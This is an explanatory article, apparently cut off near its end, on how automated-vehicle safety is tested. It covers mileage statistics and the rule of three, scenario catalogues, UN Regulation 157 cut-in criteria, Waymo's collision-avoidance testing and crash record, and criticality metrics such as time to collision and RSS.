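# Learned traffic-scene generators and scenario catalogues in automated-vehicle safety testing: what each can certify

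## What does a test have to show before an automated vehicle can be called safe?

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can drive itself for at least part of a journey, with nobody steering or braking. Robotaxis of this kind already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Before a maker puts such a vehicle on public roads, it has to show that the vehicle will cope with the traffic there. The UN rules of June 2026 require the vehicle to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Makers test on tracks, on public roads and in simulation, where a computer plays out traffic around a virtual copy of the vehicle. Engineers can write a catalogue of traffic situations to simulate, or they can train a statistical model on recordings of real traffic and use it to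 generate new situations. Whether tests from either source can show that a vehicle is safe depends on exactly what the tester is claiming.

### The terms

The object under test is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is switched on. The legal definition of driving in the West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* covers every real-time function that a vehicle needs in traffic, but not trip scheduling or the choice of destination. Under this definition, an ADS has driven badly if it turns into the oncoming lane, but not if it takes a slow route.

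An automated driving system (ADS) is designed for a particular set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, includes the ODD in its definition of an ADS. A safety claim has no clear meaning unless it specifies the ODD. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo publishes a crash record from American cities with no appreciable snowfall. That record is not evidence about driving on snow, and Waymo does not present it as such.

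A scene is a snapshot of the road and every road user on it, with their positions, sizes, headings and speeds. For example, the ADS might be in the middle lane of a freeway at 65 mph, with a truck ahead and a car alongside the ADS in the next lane. A scenario is a scene and how it unfolds over several seconds. If the car swings into the gap behind the truck and brakes, the whole episode is a scenario that engineers call a cut-in. A failure is an outcome the test forbids, usually a collision involving the ADS. Testers may also forbid other outcomes, such as running a red light or driving into a closed lane, so the same drive can pass under one definition of failure and fail under another.

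Exposure is how often a situation occurs per mile or hour of real driving in the ODD. It is needed to estimate risk on the road from test results. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to estimate an ADS's risk by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability that the ADS crashes in it and by the harm the crash would cause, then adding up the products over all scenarios in the ODD. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens once every 1,000 miles and the ADS crashes in one of every 10,000 of them. Sharp cut-ins then cause one crash per 10 million miles. In a city where sharp cut-ins are ten times as common, the same ADS, with the same test results, would have ten times as many of these crashes per mile.

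### Why not simply drive it and count?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gave the first well-known explanation of why road testing, the most obvious test of an ADS, is impractical as proof of safety before deployment. The argument uses only simple arithmetic.

Let F be the probability that the ADS fails in any given mile, and assume that F stays the same from mile to mile and that one mile's outcome has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through a single mile is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n. Now suppose that the ADS has in fact driven n miles without a failure. A tester working at 95% confidence rejects every value of F that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the solution of

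(1 − F)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so F is about 3/n. If there are no failures in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below r takes about 3/r failure-free miles. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 at 99% and 0.7 at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, according to Kalra and Paddock.

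American drivers have roughly three ordinary crashes per million miles, though the figure depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. From police reports for 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a collision between two cars is one crash with two crashed vehicles. The second rate is the right comparison for a fleet that counts only its own cars. At a round rate of 3 per million, the rule of three requires 3 / 0.000003, or one million, crash-free miles. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would cover that distance in 17 days.

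NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Dividing three by that rate gives a requirement of about 273 million miles without a death, which would take the same 100 cars more than twelve years. Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles using the 2013 rate of 1.09. The requirement grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million miles.

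A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. One death raises the distance needed from 273 million miles to about 430 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take their 100 cars 400 years.

### What the largest fleets have driven

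When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained operators ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the 220.6 million it reported for the end of March. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to a short Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles in early December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether that includes miles with a human supervisor.

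Waymo has now passed the distance that the rule of three prescribes for deaths. That distance alone does not establish the rule's 3/n bound, which holds only for a run with no deaths, because Waymo groups fatal crashes with those causing serious injury. Its figures imply about three crashes in that joint category, against some 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. For injuries, the road record is strong evidence, as Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

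However, all of this evidence arrived after the cars were carrying passengers. A company deciding whether to start driverless service does not yet have 300 million driverless miles to cite. A maker entering the market today still faces the problem Kalra and Paddock described, and Waymo faces it to some extent with each new version of its software, because the rule of three assumes a fixed F and an update can change F in either direction. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists.

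Waymo's low crash rate can be accurate and still give no assurance about freeway construction zones. The same article reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and in a separate incident a Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective measures, but cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would not include them. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways.

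One fair objection to the mileage argument is that it leaves out everything known about the ADS except how far it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a safety researcher, argues that nobody builds such a vehicle without many precautions, so the sensible question is how much road driving adds to the confidence people already had. As a simplified example, suppose an ADS is either good, causing 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, causing 2. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is 90% if the ADS is good and 14% if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, an engineer who was 50% sure that the ADS was good would be 87% sure after such a run. One who started at 95% would end above 99%, and one who started at 10% would reach only 43%. The researcher concedes that the result depends heavily on the starting point and that strong claims remain hard to prove. Testing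 before deployment is one of the main places that initial confidence can come from.

### Five claims

People mean quite different things when they say that an ADS "passed its safety tests." It helps to separate five claims, each of which requires different evidence.

1. A failure exists. One failure that the tester can reproduce is enough, provided that the situation could really arise in the ODD and that the failure is not a fault of the simulator.
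2. The ADS passes this exact case. The evidence is a run of that case against a pass mark fixed in advance, with repeats if chance plays any part in the outcome.
3. The ADS is competent across a range of cases, for instance all cut-ins within certain speeds and gaps. This takes passes at many points throughout the range and a reason to believe that no failure hides between them.
4. The tests cover the ODD. Here the tester needs an account of what can occur in the ODD, rare situations included, that does not itself derive from the tests, and a measured comparison of the tests with it.
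5. The ADS fails at no more than a stated rate. To justify this the tester must know the exposure of the situations tested and must have enough results for an upper bound, whether by running situations as often as they occur or by importance sampling, which runs the dangerous ones more often and corrects for it afterwards.

These are not successive levels that each include the ones below. An ADS with one proven failure may still have a very low failure rate if the situation that causes it is rare enough. Coverage is a property of the tests, not the ADS, so a set of tests could cover the ODD well even if the ADS failed half of them. The events in California involved a system that had a good crash rate on surface streets but did not handle a particular situation.

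Makers and regulators already use some of these distinctions. A maker seeking approval assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system carries no unreasonable risk. Op den Camp and de Gelder want the safety case to include a matrix of tests for each requirement, with a pass or fail for every test, and an explanation of how the maker compiled the matrix and how well it covers the ODD. A maker can have passing results without good coverage, and the reverse. The two researchers also say that computer-based results count only if the maker has validated the simulator and the tools that selected the tests.

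### Two ways to get test cases

A scenario catalogue is a list of scenario types chosen by people, each with parameters and ranges to test. The entry for a cut-in might specify the speed of the ADS, the speed of the other car, the gap it moves into and how hard it then brakes. Picking a value for each parameter gives engineers a concrete test they can run in a simulator or on a test track. They draw the entries from their knowledge of driving, accident records and recordings of everyday traffic. Several organisations keep these entries in databases. Op den Camp and de Gelder give SafetyPool and StreetWise as examples, and describe European projects that link such databases so that a maker can search them together for scenarios that fit a given ODD.

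A learned generator is a model fitted to recorded traffic, from which a tester samples new scenes or scenarios. Developers train it on many recorded scenes, each with the positions, sizes, headings and speeds of the road users, and adjust its parameters until the scenes it produces resemble the recorded ones. They do not define manoeuvres such as cut-ins for it. The tester can then draw as many samples as computing time allows, put the ADS in place of one of the vehicles, and run the simulation. A single sample may contain a dozen or more road users whose movements depend on one another, as when one car hesitates at an intersection and holds up three others.

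## How is a scenario catalogue built, and what does passing it prove?

A catalogue entry is first written as a sentence, then converted into a list of numbers that a simulator can run. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) calls the successive stages functional, logical and concrete scenarios. Carmakers need all three because safety experts have to discuss a scenario early in development, when words work best, and a computer has to execute it later.

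A functional scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary. For a cut-in, it might read, "On a straight motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the ADS."

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. The ADS might drive at 40 to 130 km/h and the other car at 20 to 120 km/h. The gap between them might be 2 to 60 metres when the other car visibly starts to move over, and the other car might move sideways at 0.3 to 2 m/s. Engineers can add conditions that link parameters, in this case that the other car must be slower. They can also give each range a probability distribution that records how often each value occurs on real roads. Menzel and his co-authors make these distributions optional, and a catalogue without them contains no information about exposure.

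A concrete scenario fixes every value. For example, the ADS drives at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h, with a gap of 11 metres and a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Only a concrete scenario can be run, and it becomes a test case when someone adds a pass criterion, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). The term "concrete" is still somewhat ambiguous, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix a few attributes from those that fix the whole trajectory. The example above fixes only a few attributes, since it doesn't specify whether the other car brakes after cutting in.

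### Where the entries come from

A scenario catalogue can start from crash records. Analysts sort crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. The resulting list of types is called a pre-crash typology. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes checking Waymo's scenarios against three national American crash databases to confirm that the scenarios include every known type of crash. Such databases rely on police reports and later investigations, so they contain little about the seconds before impact, and they miss many minor crashes. Waymo therefore also used naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors to record everyday driving.

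Hazard analysis starts from the vehicle's design. Experts list what the ADS could get wrong and combine each malfunction with the roads and road users it might meet. Menzel and his co-authors cite a German project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, where analysts went through all possible combinations of scenario elements together with descriptions of functional failures. This method can add a scenario to the catalogue before any such crash has happened. Traffic law also supplies scenarios, such as tests of whether the ADS obeys a speed limit or a solid lane marking.

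Recorded driving shows how often events happen and at what speeds and gaps, information that these sources mostly lack. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Dutch research organisation TNO uses such recordings to build its scenario database, StreetWise. The process begins with a list of the objects that a sensor-equipped car detected, with the type, position, speed and heading of each one over time. Software divides this record into simple activities such as "decelerating" or "changing lane to the left", then applies mining rules to find combinations of them. For example, a vehicle that changes lane and ends up directly in front of the recording car counts as a cut-in. For each cut-in, the software computes parameters such as speed and gap. Once enough cut-ins have accumulated, TNO can estimate how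 often they occur per hour and how their parameters are distributed.

TNO uses these estimates to give a number to "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase from UN rules. The tester picks a threshold rate and widens the parameter range until cut-ins outside it occur no more often than that rate:

exposure × (share of cut-ins outside the range) = threshold.

Suppose cut-ins happen twice an hour and the threshold is one per 10,000 hours. The range must then include all but one in 20,000 cut-ins. A thousand hours of recording would contain only about 2,000, so the edge of the range is probably more extreme than any cut-in recorded. One of TNO's methods fits a curve to the most extreme cases observed and extends it. This is reasonable if rarer cut-ins continue the same pattern, but we can't confirm that from the recordings.

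The database also grows more slowly than the list of scenario categories people can describe. StreetWise can detect dozens of categories automatically, but TNO has described many others and not yet written software to detect them. De Gelder and colleagues say that a new type of scenario can still appear after millions of kilometres of driving.

### The lane-keeping tests of UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a small catalogue with legal force. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

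The regulation singles out cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead as critical disturbances. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal something stationary beyond it.

In the track braking test, the lead vehicle must slow at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The ADS must avoid a collision even if the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. At 60 km/h this distance is 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds of travel. In the cut-out test, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian dummy, a blocked lane, or several obstacles in a row. The cut-in test varies the gap, closing speed and sideways speed, using cars and, where suitable dummies exist, motorcycles.

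The approval authority picks the exact values, so the maker cannot tune the ADS to a published list. Under the regulation, the track tests are "a minimum set", and the authority may add more. The maker may use simulation to support its safety argument, but not to replace the physical tests.

### Which collisions must the ADS avoid?

No driver, human or automated, can avoid a collision in every cut-in. The regulation therefore has to separate the collisions that the ADS must prevent from those that it may fail to prevent. Its annex does this by simulating a "competent and careful" human driver, and it offers two models of that driver as guidance.

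| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react to a cut-in when | the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane and less than 2 s from collision | the other car is moving over and either of two risk scores rises above zero |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | no separate allowance |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full force | 12.65 m/s³ |
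| Hardest braking | 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s² (0.85 g once the other car is fully in front) | 6 m/s² |
| Gentler braking | none | up to 4 m/s² when the risk is lower |

The first model is simple enough to apply by hand to the concrete cut-in from earlier. The ADS closes on the other car at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres during the 1.15 seconds of judgement and delay, and by another 2.9 metres while the braking builds up. Full braking then removes the remaining 3.3 m/s of closing speed within 0.7 metres. The modelled driver therefore needs 10 metres in total, so the collision is preventable with the 11-metre gap but unpreventable with a 9-metre gap.

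The cut-in with a 9-metre gap, unpreventable under the annex's first model, is preventable under its second. The driver in the second model brakes less hard but starts reacting as soon as the other car moves towards the lane. If the other car crosses at a steady 1 m/s, braking begins about 0.8 seconds earlier than in the first model, and even gentle braking is enough to avoid a collision.

The main text of the regulation also has its own rule for cut-ins, which applies if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, exceeds

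closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Multiplying this by the closing speed gives the distance needed to remove that speed at 6 m/s², plus the distance travelled at that speed in 0.35 seconds. In the example, the total is 4.5 metres. The rule applies to the gap when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, which is a later moment than the first driver model uses. On a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.9 metres wide reaches that point about 0.7 seconds after drifting 0.375 metres. By then a 9-metre gap has shrunk to 5 metres, which is still more than 4.5, so the ADS must avoid a collision that the first modelled driver would have had. According to the annex, an ADS may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

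Approval authorities must choose test values that include difficult cases and, where these exist, unavoidable ones. Under the first model, a case is difficult if preventing the collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, and unavoidable if braking at 7.6 m/s² cannot prevent it. In unavoidable cases the ADS may crash, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it drives.

### What the ISO standards add

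Regulation 157 specifies what authorities should test for one kind of system. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover the choice of tests more generally. ISO 34502 sets out a process for finding critical scenarios and evaluating an ADS in them. According to the scope statement reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, it applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. Kusano and colleagues report that the draft of ISO 34502 offered two ways to set a target. A maker could require the ADS to match a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or cap how often the ADS may behave hazardously, which, unlike the first option, requires exposure data.

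ISO 34505, published in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. Testers rank scenarios by criteria such as criticality, complexity and exposure. They then give each test case an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform such as a simulator or track, and an expected result. After the test, they compare the case that ran with the one they specified. If a robot car on the track cuts in at 12 metres instead of 11, the result applies to the 12-metre case. For virtual tests, they also check whether the simulation was valid.

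According to a note in the standard, any exact concrete scenario has zero probability when its parameters are continuous. For example, no real cut-in has a gap of exactly 11 metres. Exposure therefore applies to a set of similar scenarios. To say how much a pass matters on the road, the tester has to decide which similar scenarios the tested one represents and justify that choice.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

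Kusano and colleagues (2022) describe in unusual detail how Waymo used a scenario catalogue for city driving before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The service did not include freeways at the time. Waymo had already outlined the programme in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as by running a red light, and that require the ADS to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo built the first scenarios by combining types of road user, manoeuvres and road features, then removing combinations that could not lead to a conflict or lay outside the ODD. It then compared the list with crash data and added new conflicts that its test cars met on the road. Many of the simulations replay sensor data from staged encounters on a test track, sometimes changing the other road users' positions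 or speeds to make the conflict more urgent. This keeps realistic sensor noise in the test without endangering people on the track.

Waymo compared the ADS with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a simulated human who is sober and always looking at the danger. When NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. That is a demanding standard, because no real driver watches the road all the time. The model also gets the best result out of braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a human has to choose one.

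To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injury events within each group of similar conflicts. It also had to do so for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. A crash between vehicles counted as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The grouping prevents good results in easy conflicts from offsetting poor ones in other groups, but within a group the ADS can still fail individual cases that NIEON would pass.

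Waymo also checked that the cases could distinguish good driving from bad by running NIEON with several response times and testing statistically whether slower versions failed more often in each group of cases. If they did not, the cases in that group were too easy or too hard, and the engineers added more cases.

The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say they did not intend to estimate a crash rate. The tests leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examined separately, and events after an evasive manoeuvre, such as another car hitting the ADS once it has stopped. The crash record discussed above, which Waymo has published since 2022, measures a crash rate but cannot show how the ADS would have handled each conflict in the catalogue.

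### What a pass proves

A pass in a concrete test is good evidence that the same software will handle the same case again, if the test reproduces the real situation well and chance plays little part. Makers usually want to claim more, for instance that the ADS can handle cut-ins in general.

Trying every combination of values is not practical. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 concrete cases, five give 100,000 and eight give 100 million. If each case takes ten seconds to simulate, the 100 million cases for one logical scenario take one computer about 32 years, or 1,000 computers about 12 days. A TNO catalogue for Singapore has 67 scenario categories, and at eight parameters each they would take the 1,000 computers more than two years. Waymo wanted results within several weeks of choosing a new software version. Eight parameters is not excessive, since Regulation 157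 lists thirteen for the vehicles' sizes, positions and movements alone.

Makers therefore test a selection. Kusano and colleagues chose representative cases from many types of conflict instead of searching each type exhaustively. Whether passing one test implies passing similar ones depends on how the ADS works. If it only brakes, and always at the same moment, passing with an 11-metre gap implies passing with a 12-metre gap, other things being equal. But an ADS that can either brake or swerve might brake at 11 metres, swerve at 12 and hit a car in the next lane. Engineers can look for such switches by testing more densely where the ADS's behaviour changes, but they have to know or guess where that is.

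Even a full grid can miss a failure. Suppose the ADS fails only within a small pocket that spans 5% of the range of each of eight parameters. Ten evenly spaced values are about 11% of the range apart, so for each parameter, the chance that one of them falls inside the pocket is less than half. The chance that any of the grid's 100 million tests falls inside the pocket on all eight parameters is therefore below 1 in 250. A pocket this small matters little unless real traffic often enters it. The grid is much more likely to find a failure that depends on only two or three of the parameters.

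Passing a catalogue's tests proves almost nothing about scenario types it doesn't list. Passing every cut-in test does not show that the ADS can handle a mattress falling off a truck. Real situations also combine scenarios that a catalogue lists separately. De Gelder and colleagues point out that consumer tests of emergency braking usually involve one car and one collision partner, although the real situation behind a test may have involved several road users. Menzel and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles. Waymo used other methods, such as simulating its new software on recordings of ordinary driving, to look for dangers that nobody had listed.

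The road tests in Regulation 157 do not fill this gap. They require at least five hours in heavy congestion, plus at least ten hours in free-flowing traffic if the ODD includes it. By the rule of three, 15 hours without a failure show only that the ADS fails less than about once every five hours. The tests are meant to check normal driving and point authorities to areas that need a closer look.

Despite these limits, a catalogue makes several things possible that mileage cannot. A maker can rerun the same cases after every software update and see whether the new version fails any that the old one passed. An official with no training in statistics can read an entry, understand what the ADS faced and object that the gap was too generous. Failures are also easier to judge, because the maker cannot blame bad luck if the other car caused the conflict and a reference driver would have avoided the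 crash.

Engineers can also write entries for rules that ordinary traffic seldom tests. Regulation 157 suggests that authorities consider wrong-way drivers, hidden lane markings and emergency workers directing traffic. The road test must include speed limits and road signs, but work zones, closed lanes and approaching emergency vehicles are only recommended. If none of these appears during the test, the manufacturer may submit documents instead, with the authority's agreement.

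## Which measurements decide that a scene is dangerous?

A single catalogue entry can yield thousands of cut-ins, and a learned generator can produce unlimited scenes, so testers need an automatic way to pick out the dangerous ones. They use criticality metrics, which are calculated from road users' motion and measure how close an encounter came to a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews several dozen. Many of the best-known date from the 1970s, when researchers studied near misses between human drivers because crashes were too rare to learn from.

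### One cut-in, four metrics

Suppose the ADS is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway when a car travelling at 20 m/s moves into its lane 25 metres ahead.

Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is 25 / 10 here, or 2.5 seconds. It is the time left before impact if both road users keep their current speed and direction, and it is infinite if they would never collide. It does not measure how hard the collision would be to avoid or how severe it would be. It also does not account for the car in front braking. If that car braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with its rear bumper 50 metres ahead of the ADS's current position. The ADS, braking just as hard after 0.75 seconds, would need 79 metres to stop.

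Required deceleration, also called the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the constant braking that just removes the closing speed before the gap closes:

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

In the example this is 100 / 50, or 2 m/s², which is gentle braking. The formula assumes braking starts at once. After 0.75 seconds of reaction time, the gap is down to 17.5 metres and the required deceleration rises to about 2.9 m/s². The formula also leaves out steering and road grip. A car can easily brake at 2.9 m/s² on dry asphalt but not on ice.

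Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths overlap and the other entering it:

time the second enters − time the first leaves.

If a cyclist clears the area at 10.0 seconds and a car enters it at 11.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Testers can compute it only after the encounter is over, so it describes a scenario and not a scene. It leaves out speed, and it is the same whether the car braked hard to let the cyclist through or its driver never noticed the cyclist. In a cut-in, both cars continue along the same lane, so there is no natural area to choose. An ADS that did not brake would reach the spot where the other car's rear bumper is now 0.83 seconds later, but a spot further along the lane would give a smaller number.

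Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, defines a safe following distance for a pessimistic case. The car behind speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it must then apply at minimum, and B is the front car's hardest braking. With ρ = 0.75 s, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 97 metres, nearly four times the actual gap. Raising b to 8 m/s² cuts it to 60 metres, so the result depends heavily on values that somebody has to choose.

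RSS classes a scene as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too short, so it counts the other car in the next lane as safe until that car starts to move over. The result is either yes or no, and is the same for a gap of 25 metres as for one of 95. Westhofen and colleagues note that RSS misses some edge cases, such as slopes and changing road surfaces, and does not account for errors in the vehicle's perception.

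Now compare a cut-in in slow city traffic, with the ADS at 10 m/s and the other car 8 metres ahead at 6 m/s.

| | Motorway cut-in | City cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Required deceleration, no delay | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Required deceleration after 0.75 s | 2.9 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| RSS safe distance (actual gap) | 97 m (25 m) | 19 m (8 m) |

The city cut-in is more dangerous when measured by time to collision, but the motorway cut-in is more dangerous when measured by required deceleration. The rankings differ because required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so a faster approach needs harder braking even when the time left is the same. Neither metric accounts for injury. Westhofen and colleagues quote a formula from crash research in which the risk of death is proportional to the fourth power of a car's change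 in speed during the collision. By this formula, the motorway crash would be about 39 times as likely to kill if nobody braked and the cars had similar masses.

### Selecting scenes and scoring the ADS

Testers use these metrics to select scenes and to score how the ADS handled them. For selection, they can filter a database of recordings, search a logical scenario for its hardest parameter values, or use a generator to produce scenes at a chosen percentile of danger. For scoring, they might compare the lowest time to collision during a run with a pass mark.

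A metric used to select scenes should flag a large share of the truly dangerous ones (high sensitivity), because a dangerous scene that it misses never becomes a test, while a false alarm only uses some simulation time. A metric used for scoring needs a pass mark that the tester can justify. It also needs few false alarms, or the maker will spend time fixing behaviour that was safe.

If the same metric is used to select scenes and to score the ADS, the score won't reveal dangers that the selection missed. When software treats vehicles as single points, time to collision is infinite in most intersection encounters, because two points almost never reach exactly the same place at the same moment. A filter based on it would discard most crossing conflicts, and a score based on it would rate the ADS as safe in any that remained. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend combining several metrics.

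The tester must also decide which road users to include in the measurement. An ADS that brakes sharply at every cut-in will keep a comfortable time to collision with the car ahead but make it more likely that the car behind hits it.

### Whose reaction does the metric assume?

Every metric assumes something about what the people or machines involved will do next. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) write in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that time to collision assumes no change of movement, while required deceleration assumes immediate braking. If the assumption is wrong for a particular driver, the metric will rank the scenes incorrectly.

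In the motorway cut-in, an ADS that responds in 0.2 seconds needs to brake at 2.2 m/s². A person who looks up after two seconds has 5 metres left and needs to brake at 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road. A scene that is routine for the ADS is therefore a crash for the person. Regulation 157 deals with this difference by fixing the response of a reference driver. This sets the performance the ADS must achieve but does not identify which scenes will be difficult for it.

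An ADS can also struggle where people do not. Suppose a lorry has stopped 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. A driver who sees it immediately needs to brake at only 1.6 m/s², so a filter tuned to human driving would discard the scene. If the ADS recognises the lorry only at 40 metres, it needs to brake at 7.8 m/s². Recordings of human driving make such scenes harder to find, because the drivers often slowed down early and the measurements therefore show no danger.

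Thresholds also vary with the setting. Jiao and colleagues point out that a time to collision of 3 seconds may be dangerous at motorway speed but not for cars slowing towards an intersection, and that a post-encroachment time of 2 seconds is risky between cars but common among cyclists.

### Do these metrics predict crashes?

Metrics such as time to collision identify dangerous scenes only moderately well. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that there is no agreed danger threshold for time to collision between about 1 and 2.5 seconds, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It holds that such metrics can rank encounters by severity but are unreliable measures of absolute risk.

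Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, tested risk metrics on 658 reconstructed crashes and 40,417 conflicts that did not end in a crash. For each tenth of a second in the last three seconds, they measured how often a metric rated a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen conflict. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect metric would score 1. Time to collision and required deceleration both averaged 0.684, and both scored below 0.6 three seconds before impact.

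The researchers' own metric, evasive acceleration, averaged 0.889. It is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would avoid the collision. In one merging encounter from their data, a two-dimensional version of time to collision reached its minimum of 1.64 seconds after one car had already yielded, when the evasive acceleration was only 0.07 m/s². A tester who scored the encounter by its lowest time to collision would have picked a moment when the danger had nearly passed.

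All the crashes in this study came from one database and all the harmless conflicts from others, so some of the measured difference may reflect differences between the databases. Crashes also make up a far larger share of the study's data than of real traffic. At the strictest threshold, which only 0.5% of the harmless conflicts exceeded, Cheng and colleagues expect an alert every 77 minutes in their urban data. A car that averages 25 mph and has 3 crashes per million miles would crash about once every 13,000 hours. The comparison is rough because the urban data come from intersections, where conflicts are concentrated, but it suggests thousands of alerts for every crash.

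Researchers have also begun to learn risk from ordinary driving, without any examples of crashes. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, trained a neural network to estimate how much space road users normally keep in a given situation, based on their speeds, sizes and directions. Their score is

log₁₀[ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)],

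where p is the share of comparable encounters with the same spacing or less. If p is one in 1,000, the fraction inside the brackets is 693, meaning that among 693 comparable encounters there is an even chance that none is closer. The score is then 2.8. The method assumes that collisions grow out of ordinary interactions and that, in the same situation, less space always means more risk.

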